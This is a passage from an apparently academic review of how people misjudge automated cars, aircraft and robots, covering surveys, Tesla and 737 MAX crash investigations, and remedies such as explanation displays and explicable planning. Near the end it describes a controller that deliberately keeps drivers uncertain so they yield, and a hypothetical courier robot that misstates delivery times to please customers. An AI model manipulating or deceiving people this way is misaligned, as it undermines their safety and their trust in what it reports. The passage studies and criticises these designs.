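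### Names, and cars that people treat as self-driving

Teoh (2020), in *What's in a name?*, reports a 2018 telephone survey of 2,005 American drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. Each driver heard two of five system names, chosen at random, and said which activities would be safe while the system was on. Drivers were not told anything else about the systems, including who made them. According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48 per cent of the people asked about "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33 per cent or fewer for each of the other names. Six per cent thought it would be safe to nap, compared with 3 per cent for the others.

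Because the names were assigned at random, they must be the cause of the differences. But some people will have recognised Autopilot as Tesla's, so the effect may include what they had heard about Tesla. Another survey in the same year, by the motoring organisation AAA, asked about names such as Autopilot, ProPILOT and Pilot Assist together. CollisionWeek's *AAA Research Shows 4 In 10 People Misjudge Driving Systems’ Ability* (2018) reports that 40 per cent of Americans expected systems with such names to be able to drive the car by themselves.

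Few of Teoh's respondents had experience of these systems. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024), in *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, surveyed 200 regular users of General Motors' Super Cruise, 202 of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist and 202 of Tesla's Autopilot. Fifty-three per cent of Super Cruise users were comfortable treating their car as self-driving, as were 42 per cent of Autopilot users and 12 per cent of ProPILOT Assist users.

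The gap between ProPILOT Assist and the other two is far too large to be due to chance, but its cause is unclear. Super Cruise allows hands-free driving, and IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) describes television commercials in which its drivers pat their laps and clap along to a song. The owners also differed. Most Super Cruise owners were over 50, a quarter of Autopilot owners were under 35, and both groups were mostly male. Drivers' comfort also doesn't show that they misjudged what the car would do, since some may have known that it needed watching and decided not to watch it.

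Drivers can also understand the rules a system follows but misread what it is doing at a given moment. In a display study that IIHS published alongside the survey of names, 80 volunteers watched videos filmed from behind the wheel of a Mercedes. Most struggled to understand what was happening when the cruise control had not detected the car ahead because that car was still out of range. A driver who knows that the system slows for vehicles it has detected will still wrongly expect it to slow if they think it has detected the car ahead.

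### A false belief about steering

IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports the survey that comes closest to measuring a false belief about dynamics. Mueller showed 1,260 owners a video in which a driver gently steers from one side of the lane to the other while the automation is on, then asked what their own car would do if they did the same. IIHS knew the right answers from its own tests. Ford's and Nissan's systems keep helping to steer. Tesla's switches off until the driver turns it back on. General Motors' stops and can resume only after the driver has returned to the centre of the lane and let go of the steering wheel.

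Most owners thought their system stayed on, including those whose systems did not. This question was directly about how the car moves, unlike one about whether napping is safe.

Mueller also showed the owners a pickup truck towing a trailer that weaved in and out of the next lane, and asked what they would do while passing it. Owners of the Ford and Nissan systems were 48 per cent less likely than the others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel, and 29 per cent more likely to say they would steer towards one side of the lane. Stated beliefs therefore do not seem to determine behaviour, since the two groups mostly believed the same thing but answered differently.

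Mueller's explanation is that drivers become reluctant to steer if they have to reactivate the system every time, whatever they think about its design. If she is right, owners have learned something from using the car that they get wrong on a questionnaire. Similarly, drivers can change lanes correctly while misunderstanding how the steering wheel works. Hands-free driving can't easily explain the result, since each group contained one system that allows it and one that doesn't. But the participants were answering questions about videos, and owners of different makes may differ in other ways.

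### The newest figures

Some drivers don't know what equipment their car has. *Do I have it?* (Mohammad, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a mid-2025 survey of 1,487 American owners of cars from model year 2021 or later. A published catalogue listed adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance as standard on all of these cars, but 17.1 per cent of owners believed that their car lacked adaptive cruise control, and 29.4 per cent believed that it lacked lane-keeping assistance.

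A driver who doesn't know their car has lane keeping may be startled when the steering wheel moves. Expecting help from a system the car doesn't have is probably more dangerous, but this survey could not detect that error because every car in it was supposed to have both systems. A few owners may also have been right that their car lacked a system the catalogue listed.

The AAA Foundation's latest survey, *Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Mason, Reyes and colleagues, 2026), covers people who already know that they have such systems. It included 3,466 drivers, 2,267 of whom had bought their car in the past five years. Buyers of new cars got 64.7 per cent of the true-or-false questions about adaptive cruise control right, and buyers of used cars 65.1 per cent. Scores on lane centring were about two points higher.

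Those scores are less impressive than they look, since guessing would get half the questions right. Suppose an owner knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest. Then

k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.65,

so k is 0.30, and the owner knows less than a third of the answers. But an owner who never guesses, knows 65 per cent of the answers and is firmly wrong about the other 35 per cent would get the same score. The first owner is mostly ignorant and the second has a good many false beliefs. A total score can't tell them apart.

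Mason and colleagues also asked how confident people were in their answers. New-car buyers' confidence about cruise control averaged 65.3 per cent, almost the same as their average score. But the ratio of confidence to score varied widely between buyers (mean 1.09, standard deviation 0.54), so many were much more or much less confident than their answers justified.

Only 2 per cent of buyers with adaptive cruise control said they didn't understand it. Forty-four per cent of new-car buyers rated their understanding at the highest of five levels, compared with 38 per cent of used-car buyers, although the two groups scored the same on the test. About three in ten buyers weren't sure whether their cruise control worked in stop-and-go traffic.

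These gaps are easy to explain. Fewer than one in six buyers said the seller had told them what the systems need to work, or when they might not work as expected. Most of those who tried to learn about their cruise control did so by driving with it or reading the manual. Beggiato's drivers had also read the manual, but they tended to forget limitations they never encountered. Only about one in seven of Mason and colleagues' buyers reported an experience with cruise control that didn't match their expectations.

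Mason and colleagues recruited their respondents through an online crowdsourcing site, so the percentages may not hold for all drivers. The surveys used different questions, so they cannot show whether owners have become better informed since 2018. The recent figures do show that partial and mistaken understanding is still common among people who drive these cars every week.

### Nurses who felt they understood a robot

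Surveys of this kind question people once, but in *Dynamics of Mental Models*, Gebellí, Garell and colleagues (2025) followed 31 nurses and nursing assistants for five weeks while a robot patrolled the rehabilitation unit where they worked. The robot looked into patients' rooms and sent an alert to the staff's phones when it detected someone lying on the floor, someone standing alone, or a closed door that should have been open. It worked day and night, and the researchers mostly stayed away.

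The staff filled in 105 questionnaires. Each had six multiple-choice questions about the robot, such as what it would do after finding a closed door, and staff also rated how well they understood each point. The researchers converted the answers and ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Each question had five options, so guessing would score about 0.2.

Before the robot started work, staff attended a tutorial that covered only some of the questions on the questionnaire. Nineteen people completed the questionnaire before and after the tutorial.

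| Questions | Felt understanding, before and after | Actual understanding, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Covered in the tutorial | 0.14 → 0.53 | 0.13 → 0.42 |
| Not covered in the tutorial | 0.16 → 0.41 | 0.24 → 0.30 |

After the tutorial, people felt much better informed about the points it didn't cover (p < 0.001), but the small rise in their scores on those points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.37). Learning about one part of the robot seems to have made them feel they understood the rest.

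Staff who had spent more hours logged in to the robot's app also felt that they understood the robot better, even on points they had no means of learning about (a correlation of 0.30), but their answers on those points were worse (−0.40). Gebellí and colleagues suggest that the robot didn't work the way people intuitively expected, and that nothing corrected their expectations.

The drop in accuracy calls for some caution because the correlations rest on 67 questionnaires, many from the same people, and staff who used the app most may have differed from the others to begin with. When the researchers compared people by weeks worked alongside the robot, the pattern was similar but not statistically significant. The points that staff couldn't learn about concerned how the robot detects a standing person or a closed door, not what it does next, so this is indirect evidence about beliefs about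 how robots move. It is better evidence against relying on users' own reports, since people on this ward grew more certain about things they were still more or less guessing at.

### The investigation of Tesla's Autopilot

In August 2021 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began to investigate Tesla's Autopilot after a series of crashes, as NHTSA's *PE21-020 Upgrade to EA22-002 Detailed Summary* explains. In some of these crashes, Teslas hit emergency vehicles at the scene of earlier accidents. The investigation, which NHTSA widened in June 2022 and renamed EA22-002, covered about two million cars.

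Its results are in NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). Investigators reviewed 956 crashes and set aside 489, for instance because the data were too thin, another vehicle was at fault, or Autopilot was off. They sorted the other 467 into three groups:

- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe.
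- In 145, the car lost its grip on a wet or otherwise slippery road.
- In 111, the driver appears to have switched off the automatic steering without meaning to, and the car left the road.

The frontal collisions included 13 fatal crashes, in which 14 people died.

For NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), investigators worked out when the hazard would have come into view, to judge what a driver could have done. They had enough data to do this for 109 of the frontal crashes. In 59 of these, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before the impact, and in 19 of those for at least ten. A car at 100 km/h covers 139 metres in five seconds, nearly three times its stopping distance on a dry road. Yet in 82 per cent of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver didn't brake at all or braked less than a second before the impact.

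NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did much of the driving but did little to keep drivers attentive. The agency said this created a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do, and that the gap led to avoidable crashes. It added that the name Autopilot may lead drivers to think the automation is more capable than it is.

This is the most authoritative statement that false expectations have contributed to road deaths, but the investigators worked from videos, vehicle data and crash reports and did not measure anyone's expectations. If a driver doesn't brake for a fire engine, the data that NHTSA describes would often not show whether the driver expected the car to brake or was looking at a phone.

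The 111 cases of accidental switching-off are better evidence of a particular false belief, because survey evidence also suggests that drivers hold it. When a driver pushed against Autopilot's steering hard enough, the steering switched off but the cruise control kept holding the car's speed. In the detailed part of the analysis, 43 of 55 such cars crashed within five seconds. IIHS found that owners of systems that behave like this mostly think the automation keeps steering. A driver who believes that has no reason to take over after nudging the wheel. The belief can't fully explain the crashes, since a driver watching the road would see the car drifting out of its lane, and NHTSA blames the driver's disengagement together with the system's design.

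The crashes on slippery roads are the hardest to interpret. Drivers were using Autopilot in conditions for which Tesla didn't recommend it, perhaps because they thought the software could cope with a wet road. But people also skid without Autopilot, and NHTSA's count doesn't show how many of these drivers would have skidded anyway.

### Two fatal crashes

On 7 May 2016, a lorry turned across the path of a Tesla Model S on a highway west of Williston, Florida. The car hit the lorry, and the Tesla's driver died. NHTSA found from the car's data that Autopilot was on, that the automatic emergency braking gave no warning and did not brake, and that the driver neither braked nor steered.

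The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the trip in a 2017 report. Autopilot was on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes, and in those 37 minutes the car registered the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The driver had set the speed to 74 mph less than two minutes before the crash. Both he and the lorry driver could see far enough ahead to prevent the collision. Tesla had not designed the system to recognise a vehicle crossing the road, so the car was working as designed when it crashed.

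The NTSB blamed the lorry driver for failing to give way and the car driver for inattention caused by relying too much on the automation. It added that the car driver's use of Autopilot indicated that he did not understand its limits, and that Tesla's design had allowed him to stop paying attention for long periods. The NTSB therefore formally found that he held a false belief, but investigators inferred this from his actions because he could not tell them what he had expected.

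Press reports about the Williston crash were evidently not enough to prevent more crashes of the same kind. In March 2019, according to IIHS, a Model 3 on Autopilot in Florida went under the side of a tractor-trailer, and the car had not detected the driver's hands on the wheel. In July 2023, a Model Y hit the side of a turning tractor-trailer in Warrenton, Virginia. NHTSA says an attentive driver would have had time to avoid that crash.

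A false belief explains a 2018 crash in California much less well. Walter Huang died when his Tesla followed the wrong line on the road and steered into a damaged barrier. According to Streetsblog's *Study*, he often drove past that place on his way to work and had reportedly complained to his family that Autopilot behaved erratically there. If so, he correctly believed that the car might behave erratically at that spot. He was playing a game on his phone and did not try to brake or steer. The NTSB put distraction first among the causes, followed by Tesla's weak measures for keeping drivers engaged and poor federal oversight.

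Huang may have thought that a software update had fixed the fault, or he may have stopped thinking about it. His case shows why we shouldn't assume that a driver who fails to act must have expected the car to handle the situation.

### Recalls, courts and names since then

In December 2023, Tesla recalled every car with Autopilot, conceding that in some circumstances Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The remedy was meant to make the warnings to drivers more effective. NHTSA closed its investigation EA22-002 in April 2024 and opened a new one the same day into whether the remedy worked.

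Regulators have since turned to Tesla's more ambitious system, which it calls Full Self-Driving although the driver must still supervise it. Ott (2026), in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*, describes an investigation that began in October 2025 and covers 2.9 million vehicles. By that December, NHTSA was examining 62 complaints, after reports of cars running red lights or driving on the wrong side of the road. Many drivers involved in accidents said the car gave no warning before it behaved erratically. Tesla has responded, to regulators and in court, that it has repeatedly told drivers they must be ready to take over at any time.

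In 2019, a driver in Key Largo, Florida, was using Tesla's Autopilot when he bent down to look for a dropped phone. His car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it. He had been pressing the accelerator, which overrides the cruise control's braking. He told the court that he had expected the car to warn him and brake if something was in front of it. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million.

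This driver survived, so he could tell a court what he had believed. His account, including the detail about the accelerator, almost exactly describes a false belief about dynamics. But he gave it years later, when he had good reason to shift some of the blame. He had also taken his eyes off the road.

In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that Tesla had misled customers by using the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving", and threatened to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars in the state. By February 2026, Tesla had stopped using the name Autopilot in its marketing there. A new name is unlikely to change the beliefs of people who have driven with the system for years.

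In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson reported in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* that federal filings listed another three fatal crashes with Autopilot or FSD on. Redactions in the filings limit what the public can learn from them. A system being on is not evidence that it caused a crash or that the driver misunderstood it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people. Investigators know far more about what the pilots had been told than about what most drivers have been told. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, set further forward, which tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing wanted it to handle like the older aircraft, so it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

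MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. When that sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS tilted part of the tail to push the nose down. It stopped if the pilots countered it with the electric trim switches on their controls, but started again five seconds later if the reading was still too high.

Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual and training, so pilots moving from the older 737 still understood the controls as they worked on that aircraft. On the older 737, pulling back on the control column would stop the automatic trim from pushing the nose down. Boeing had disabled this for MCAS, which would otherwise have been useless in the situations it was meant for. The pilots' belief about the control column was therefore false for the new aircraft, which looked and felt much like the old one.

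The designers were also mistaken about how pilots would react. They assumed that a crew would quickly notice the nose going down for no apparent reason, counter it with the trim switches and, if it kept happening, cut the power to the trim motor, as a standard emergency drill required. The NTSB pointed out in a September 2019 report that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to MCAS without simulating the sensor failure that could trigger it. In the accidents, that failure also set off several alarms at once.

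On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The crew repeatedly brought the nose back up, and MCAS repeatedly pushed it down, until the aircraft hit the sea with 189 people on board. The Indonesian investigators found that the assumptions about how crews would respond had followed industry guidelines but were wrong, and that the lack of information about MCAS had made it harder for the pilots to understand what was happening. The day before, another crew had encountered the same fault in the same aircraft. They cut the power to the trim motor and landed safely, with the help of a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. Pilots could therefore recover from the fault without knowing about MCAS, but they could not be relied on to do so.

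The crash in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, which killed 157 people, is less clearly the result of a false belief. Boeing had already sent airlines a bulletin about the fault, and the crew did cut the power to the trim motor. But at high speed they couldn't move the trim by hand. They turned the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS, while the NTSB argued that the investigators had paid too little attention to what the crew did.

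The 737 MAX is the best-documented case of designers changing how a machine behaves without giving its operators a matching mental model. It also shows that accidents of this kind can happen even when operators are paying attention, since the Lion Air pilots were actively fighting to control the aircraft.

### What accident reports can't settle

Investigators usually find several causes together. In most of the Tesla crashes, the driver wasn't paying attention, the system allowed this, and the driver probably expected the car to handle the situation. That expectation may also have caused some of the inattention, as on the Volvo test track. NHTSA didn't need to separate these causes to order a remedy, and its analysis provides no way to do so.

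The lack of a comparison group is a more serious difficulty. If 60 per cent of the drivers in the frontal collisions had believed that the car would brake for anything in its way, but 60 per cent of all Autopilot users believed the same, then drivers with that belief would crash no more often than those without it. A researcher would have to ask drivers who crashed what they had expected, and ask the same of people who used the same system on similar roads without crashing. Such a study would be difficult because some of the drivers who crashed have died and many of the others have lawyers.

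Investigators rarely hear about false expectations that cause no harm. One exception is NHTSA's inquiry into Teslas that braked for no apparent reason. NHTSA counted about 25,900 reports from a fleet of 695,000 cars, none involving a crash, and closed the inquiry without requiring anything of Tesla. The drivers presumably expected their cars to keep going and were wrong, but the cars behind them evidently had room to stop.

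Even the number of crashes is uncertain. Tesla learns about crashes mainly from cars whose airbags or similar devices have deployed, and NHTSA estimates that airbags deploy in only 18 per cent of the crashes that police record. In October 2025, NHTSA wrote to Tesla about numerous crash reports that had arrived at least several months late (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025). The 467 crashes in EA22-002 are therefore an incomplete count, which can't be used to calculate a crash rate or make a fair comparison with other manufacturers. NHTSA says it did not rely on such a comparison.

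### Whether a learned reward has caused an accident

None of the investigations described here traced an accident to a reward function learned from people's mistaken feedback, the danger that Shaheen and colleagues warn of. The drivers and pilots were operating or supervising a machine, not teaching it. Boeing's engineers wrote MCAS's rules themselves, and NHTSA's findings about Autopilot concern how it kept drivers' attention, not how Tesla trained it. The investigations don't directly support the warning, but they don't count against it either, because the investigators were asking other questions.

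An accident of that kind would be hard to recognise. If the robot in Case B went over the cliff, an engineer investigating the fall would need the original feedback and would have to find out what the people who gave it had believed about the ground. The logs alone would show that the robot predicted a fall and kept going, which would suggest that someone had set the penalty too low. A vehicle's crash data typically cover speed, braking and steering in the moments before impact, and include neither the feedback used in training nor the beliefs of the people who gave it.

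The trailer example in Mueller's survey suggests how such an error could start on the road. Suppose a manufacturer trained its software on owners' steering and treated the absence of a correction as approval. An owner who doesn't steer away from the trailer may be happy with the gap. Another may dislike the gap but expect the car to move over by itself, and a third may not want to have to switch the system back on. The manufacturer would count all three as approving of the gap.

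## Trials of remedies: explaining, training and behaving as expected

If an owner wrongly expects a car to move away from a weaving trailer by itself, the manufacturer can teach the owner what the car does, which brings T^H closer to T, or change the software so that the car does move over, which brings T closer to T^H. But software can change only the behaviour it controls, so people who misjudge braking distance need either better information or a car that keeps a longer gap.

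### Showing drivers what a planner responds to

Drivers can see what an automated car does but not why, so they come up with their own explanations. Researchers at MIT and Motional, a company that develops robotaxis, built the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) to show on the dashboard what the planning software is responding to. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues first described it in a 2024 preprint, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*. *Nature* published a later version with further online studies in September 2026.

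Motional's planner generates several candidate paths. A neural network turns each path and the scene around the car into a list of numbers, z. A final layer, trained by inverse reinforcement learning on 80 hours of expert driving, converts z into a score for how closely the path resembles human driving. The car follows the path with the highest score.

CW-Net replaces that final layer with two new ones:

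score of path i = R′(C(zᵢ)).

C is a classifier that turns z into values for concepts such as "close to cyclist" and "approaching stopped vehicle". R′ calculates the score from those values alone. The researchers trained C on labelled scenes and R′ to pick the same paths as the original planner, and left the rest of the network unchanged. In simulation, driving performance changed by less than 1 per cent.

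R′ receives only the concept values, so the numbers on the dashboard determine which path the planner chooses. Kenny and colleagues call such explanations causally faithful. A language model that explains a stop afterwards could give a reason that sounds just as sensible but had nothing to do with the decision.

A faithful explanation can still misdescribe the road scene. In the preprint's tests on new scenes, averaged across concepts, C detected 77 per cent of the cases in which a concept applied, but only 23 per cent of its detections were correct. The planner drove almost as well with these poor labels as without them, so the concept values probably carry information that their names don't describe. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reports that training on 130 million example scenes lets CW-Net identify concepts accurately in a wide range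 of settings. But The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* notes that the published version's supplementary results also show classification errors.

### Three surprises on a test track

An experienced safety driver tried CW-Net in a real car on a closed course and a private lot. Three times, the display contradicted the driver's explanation of why the car had stopped.

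| Where the car stopped | Driver's explanation | What the display showed | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a pick-up zone | The zone | A high value for "close to another vehicle" | The car set off once the driver had moved it away from parked cars |
| Beside a traffic cone | The cone | A peak in "approaching stopped vehicle", though there was no vehicle | The car stopped in the same place without the cone |
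| In front of a cyclist | The planner had taken the cyclist into account | A value below 1 per cent for "close to cyclist" | A backup system had braked, and the planner's own paths would have hit the cyclist |

The cyclist case is the most important for safety because the driver had correctly predicted that the car would stop, but for the wrong reason. That mistake would matter if the backup failed. After noticing the low reading, the driver began switching on self-driving at lower speeds when approaching the cyclist.

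This shows that the display can change how someone drives, but the evidence comes from one driver, with no comparison driver who lacked the display. At the time, the low reading could also have meant that C had learned the concept badly, which Kenny and colleagues consider possible. Only a later analysis established that the planner had no suitable inputs for cyclists.

The team also chose a planner that was likely to surprise people. Tomov (2026), one of the researchers, who works at Motional, describes it in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* as an earlier experimental version with notable gaps. A better planner would give drivers fewer false beliefs to correct and fewer chances to learn to read the display.

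### Whether better prediction makes people safer

For the preprint, 120 people saw online reconstructions of the three events and rated how much they agreed with the driver's mistaken explanation. The average rating was 3.37 among people who saw CW-Net's explanation and 5.46 among those who saw a generic one. The gap is 1.58 standard deviations. If the ratings follow bell curves, a random person from the CW-Net group would agree less than a random person from the other group about 87 per cent of the time.

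However, only the CW-Net group had read a rival explanation just before answering. The result shows that people will give up a wrong explanation when they see a better one on a display, but not that they can predict what the car will do next.

The studies in *Nature* did test prediction. According to The Rundown, one had nine experts from Motional and 30 other people, and another compared CW-Net's explanations with information about speed and steering among 99 people. MIT News reports that the explanations significantly improved predictions, which means the improvement was unlikely to be due to chance, though it may not have been large. The 99 people watched recordings of a human driving on public roads, so their study couldn't show how supervisors respond when the planner steers them into danger.

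None of this shows that people intervene more safely. On the Volvo test track, drivers had about 1.8 seconds to start braking, and at 70 km/h a car covers 19 metres during a one-second glance at a dashboard. According to The Rundown, the researchers acknowledge on their project page that drivers needed time to interpret the percentages and that a commercial display must not distract them. CW-Net probably suits engineers and safety drivers better than commuters. An engineer who sees "approaching stopped vehicle" beside a cone can remove the cone and drive past again.

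A direct test would randomly assign drivers to see either concepts or speed, switch off the backup braking, put a dummy cyclist on a track and record when each driver brakes.

### Showing the situations that matter most

People who are about to supervise a robot often hear only a summary of its record, such as how far it has driven without a crash. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, propose showing them its *critical states*, the situations in which it matters most which action it takes. If Q(s, a) is the value that the robot's program assigns to action a in situation s, then s is critical when

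max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t,

where the maximum and the average cover all the available actions and t is a threshold the designer sets.

Suppose a robot has four possible moves. In an open field, their values might be 5, 5, 4 and 4, so the best is half a point above the average. Beside a cliff, they might be 5, 4, 4 and −100, so the best is almost 27 points above the average. The person would watch the robot at the cliff but not in the field.

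Huang and colleagues tested this with two versions of a program that steered a car along a simulated highway. One version had much less training and failed in a few simple situations that the other handled. Sixty people saw each version in ten critical states, in random states or in a one-minute video. They then looked at pictures of traffic situations and rated how likely they would be to take control.

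People who had seen critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from the worse version (p = 0.001). The other groups didn't distinguish reliably between the two. The difference in trust ratings was in the same direction but wasn't statistically significant.

People who had seen critical states were also less inclined than the others to take control from either version, which Huang and colleagues present as a benefit. With the worse version, that could be dangerous, because the pictures included situations in which that version failed. People can learn to tell a good system from a bad one and still take control from the bad one too rarely. The participants also had as much time as they wanted to answer, and none of them had to take hold of a wheel.

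In another experiment, Huang and colleagues asked 72 people to judge programs that played the video game Pong, and gave some groups a set of critical states with one deliberate fault. People lost trust when the program made a wrong move, but their ratings didn't fall significantly when an important state was missing from the set. If a car's program attached no special importance to pedestrians on a crossing, the fault would appear as a missing state. CW-Net makes such gaps easier to notice because it keeps "close to cyclist" on the screen even when the value is almost zero.

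Huang and colleagues concede that their method puts a considerable burden on users, who need to know the task well and work out what else the robot would treat as critical.

### A robot that tracks what its partner believes

The robot could take on some of that burden if it kept an estimate of the person's beliefs and spoke up when those beliefs were wrong. Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues (2025), in *Robot, Did You Read My Mind?*, tested such a robot in an online simulation with 110 people. Participants saw a ball and a teddy bear in a room and told the robot which to tidy up first. Fog then kept them from seeing that the toys had changed places.

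The program assigns a probability to each arrangement the person might think the toys are in, and updates these probabilities based on what the person can observe. While fog hides the swap, the program has no evidence that the person's belief has changed. Once the robot reaches the wrong toy, the program can detect that the person is mistaken.

Each participant met one of four robots. The first reported the swap and asked which toy to pick up, the second reported it without asking, the third followed the instruction without mentioning the swap, and the fourth ignored both. Angelopoulos and colleagues found that a robot that took account of people's desires and beliefs was more transparent and reduced misunderstandings.

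The robots differed in politeness and obedience as well as in what they tracked, so the benefit of tracking beliefs is hard to isolate. A much simpler robot could have told everyone each time a toy was moved. Tracking is more useful when there are too many changes to announce. Also, the false belief was about where the toys were, and a belief about dynamics would be much harder for a robot to track.

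### Whether the correction lasts

A corrected belief has to last until the person needs it, which may be months later. In the critical-states and toy experiments, people gave their answers shortly after the explanation. The driver studies by Beggiato and on the Volvo test track suggest that warnings from a manual or a class often don't last until drivers need them.

Experience seems to work better, since Beggiato's simulator drivers became alert to a problem after meeting it once. Manufacturers could stage rare failures in a simulator or an empty car park, so that drivers meet them there first. The failure must have a visible result, though, unlike the Volvo's drift out of its lane, which the car corrected itself. Nobody has established how often owners would need a refresher.

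### Making the robot behave as people expect

A manufacturer can train owners, but it can't run a class for everyone who might cross the road. For pedestrians and other drivers, it may be more practical to make the vehicle do what they already expect. *Explicable planning* looks for behaviour that achieves the task reasonably well and also matches an observer's expectations. If π^H is the policy that the observer expects, the robot chooses the policy π that maximises

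V(π) − λ · D(π, π^H).

V(π) is the robot's expected score under the true dynamics, D measures how far its behaviour departs from what the observer expects, and λ sets the weight given to that departure.

In Case A of the cliff example, the shortcut is worth 6 points and the detour 2, but the person wrongly fears that the robot will slip and so expects the detour. The robot subtracts λ × D from each route's value, where D is 1 if the route is unexpected and 0 if it is expected. With λ at 10, the shortcut scores −4 and the detour 2, so the robot takes the detour. This adds four steps to each trip but avoids alarming the person.

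Gong and Zhang's *explicable policy search* extends this to robots that move continuously in settings where actions have uncertain results. It learns a *surrogate reward* from people's feedback, which measures how well behaviour fits their expectations, and adds it to the robot's ordinary reward. The surrogate can combine what people want with how they think the robot moves, so the program doesn't have to separate the two. This avoids the problem of non-identifiability in reward learning, but it also means that the surrogate goes out of date when people's beliefs change.

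In Gong and Zhang's driving study, people gave explicable policy search a mean rating of 7.6, compared with 5.9 for preference learning and 5.0 for a standard learner. These ratings are good evidence that a program can learn to drive in a way people find natural. They don't show whether people's expectations were correct, and a manufacturer would need separate evidence that the driving was safe.

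Behaving as people expect has less obvious drawbacks too. A passenger and a following driver may expect the car to move differently, and it can't satisfy both. A robot that always takes the expected detour never shows anyone that the ground it avoids is firm, so it helps preserve the false belief.

### When the expected behaviour is dangerous

Suppose instead that the person thinks the ground is firm and expects the shortcut, but the robot has a 5 per cent chance of slipping off at each of the two edge tiles. The shortcut is then worth 106 × 0.95² − 100, or about −4.3 points. The detour is still worth 2, but with λ at 10 its score drops to −8 because the person doesn't expect it. The robot therefore takes the shortcut and falls about one time in ten, even though its own model predicts the falls correctly.

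Hanni, Boateng and Zhang's *Safe Explicable Planning* adds a safety bound. The designer specifies how good a policy must be under the true dynamics, and among the policies that meet this standard, the program searches for those that best match expectations. Suppose the designer lets the robot give up at most 5 points to meet expectations. The robot may then take the needless detour in Case A, which loses 4 points, but not the shortcut on slippery ground, which loses 6.3.

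A limit on the average score can still allow a rare disaster. If the chance of slipping is 3 per cent per tile, the shortcut lowers the average score by only 2.3 points and stays within the limit, but the robot falls about 6 per cent of the time. Where a fall could hurt someone, the designer should limit the chance of falling directly.

The bound also depends on an accurate reward function. In Case B, a program that learned from a mistaken person inferred that the penalty for a fall was less than 1.2 points. With that penalty, the shortcut is worth at least 2 points, as much as the detour, even with a one-in-three chance of slipping at each edge tile, so the bound would permit it. A robot can therefore conform safely to people's expectations only if its designer has kept their false beliefs out of the penalties in its reward function.

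### Keeping drivers uncertain

Developers may also want to influence beliefs for a reason unrelated to accuracy. To stop drivers from exploiting an automated car's caution, the controller in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* chooses manoeuvres partly for their effect on φ, its estimate of how strongly the other driver believes that the car will yield. The driver's uncertainty, H, is 0 when they are sure either way and 1 when they think both equally likely. The controller tries to keep one of two costs low:

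influence cost = 0.8(1 − H)² + 0.2φ²

trust cost = 0.9H² + 0.1(1 − φ)².

When the driver thinks the car is equally likely to yield or not, the influence cost is 0.05 and the trust cost is 0.93. When the driver is 90 per cent sure that the car will yield, the costs are 0.39 and 0.20. Minimising the influence cost therefore keeps the driver uncertain, while minimising the trust cost makes the car easy to predict. An adaptive version switches to minimising the influence cost when fewer than three of its last five merges have succeeded or when φ rises above 0.7.

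Thirty people drove a simulated car with a steering wheel and pedals, meeting each version in 20 successive merges. They increasingly took advantage of the predictable version. The adaptive version made them yield significantly more, and its effect didn't differ detectably from that of constant influence. On a seven-point scale, median trust was 5 for the predictable version, 3 for the adaptive one and 2 for constant influence. Participants found the adaptive version harder to anticipate than the predictable one (median 4 versus 6).

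In the BAIT simulations, a car that was both firm and predictable did no better at making drivers yield than the one that readily gave way. This result largely follows from how the researchers programmed the simulated driver, which turned cautious when unsure of the car and aggressive after a spell of being sure. They didn't test the firm, predictable version on people, who might well yield to a car that reliably takes its turn.

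Until someone tests that, there is little reason to accept deliberate unpredictability on public roads. Accurate predictions help drivers avoid collisions, and an unpredictable controller removes some of that protection so that one car can avoid waiting.

### Correction and manipulation

In *Coadaptive Value Alignment*, Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026) call the broader problem "influential inseparability". A system that can change someone's mental state for the better can use the same means to change it for the worse. They argue that systems influence people whether or not designers plan for it, so it is safer to include the influence in the program's model, where designers can restrict it. They suggest limiting how fast a system may change someone's trust and penalising it for reducing people's autonomy, but they haven't tested either safeguard.

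Tsoi and colleagues propose rewarding a robot for people's satisfaction as well as for completing the task. Satisfaction depends partly on what people expected, so the aim can easily shift from giving people accurate expectations to pleasing them. A courier robot that needs eight minutes could please its customer more by promising fifteen than by telling the truth. Tsoi and colleagues mention exceeding low expectations as a possible strategy.

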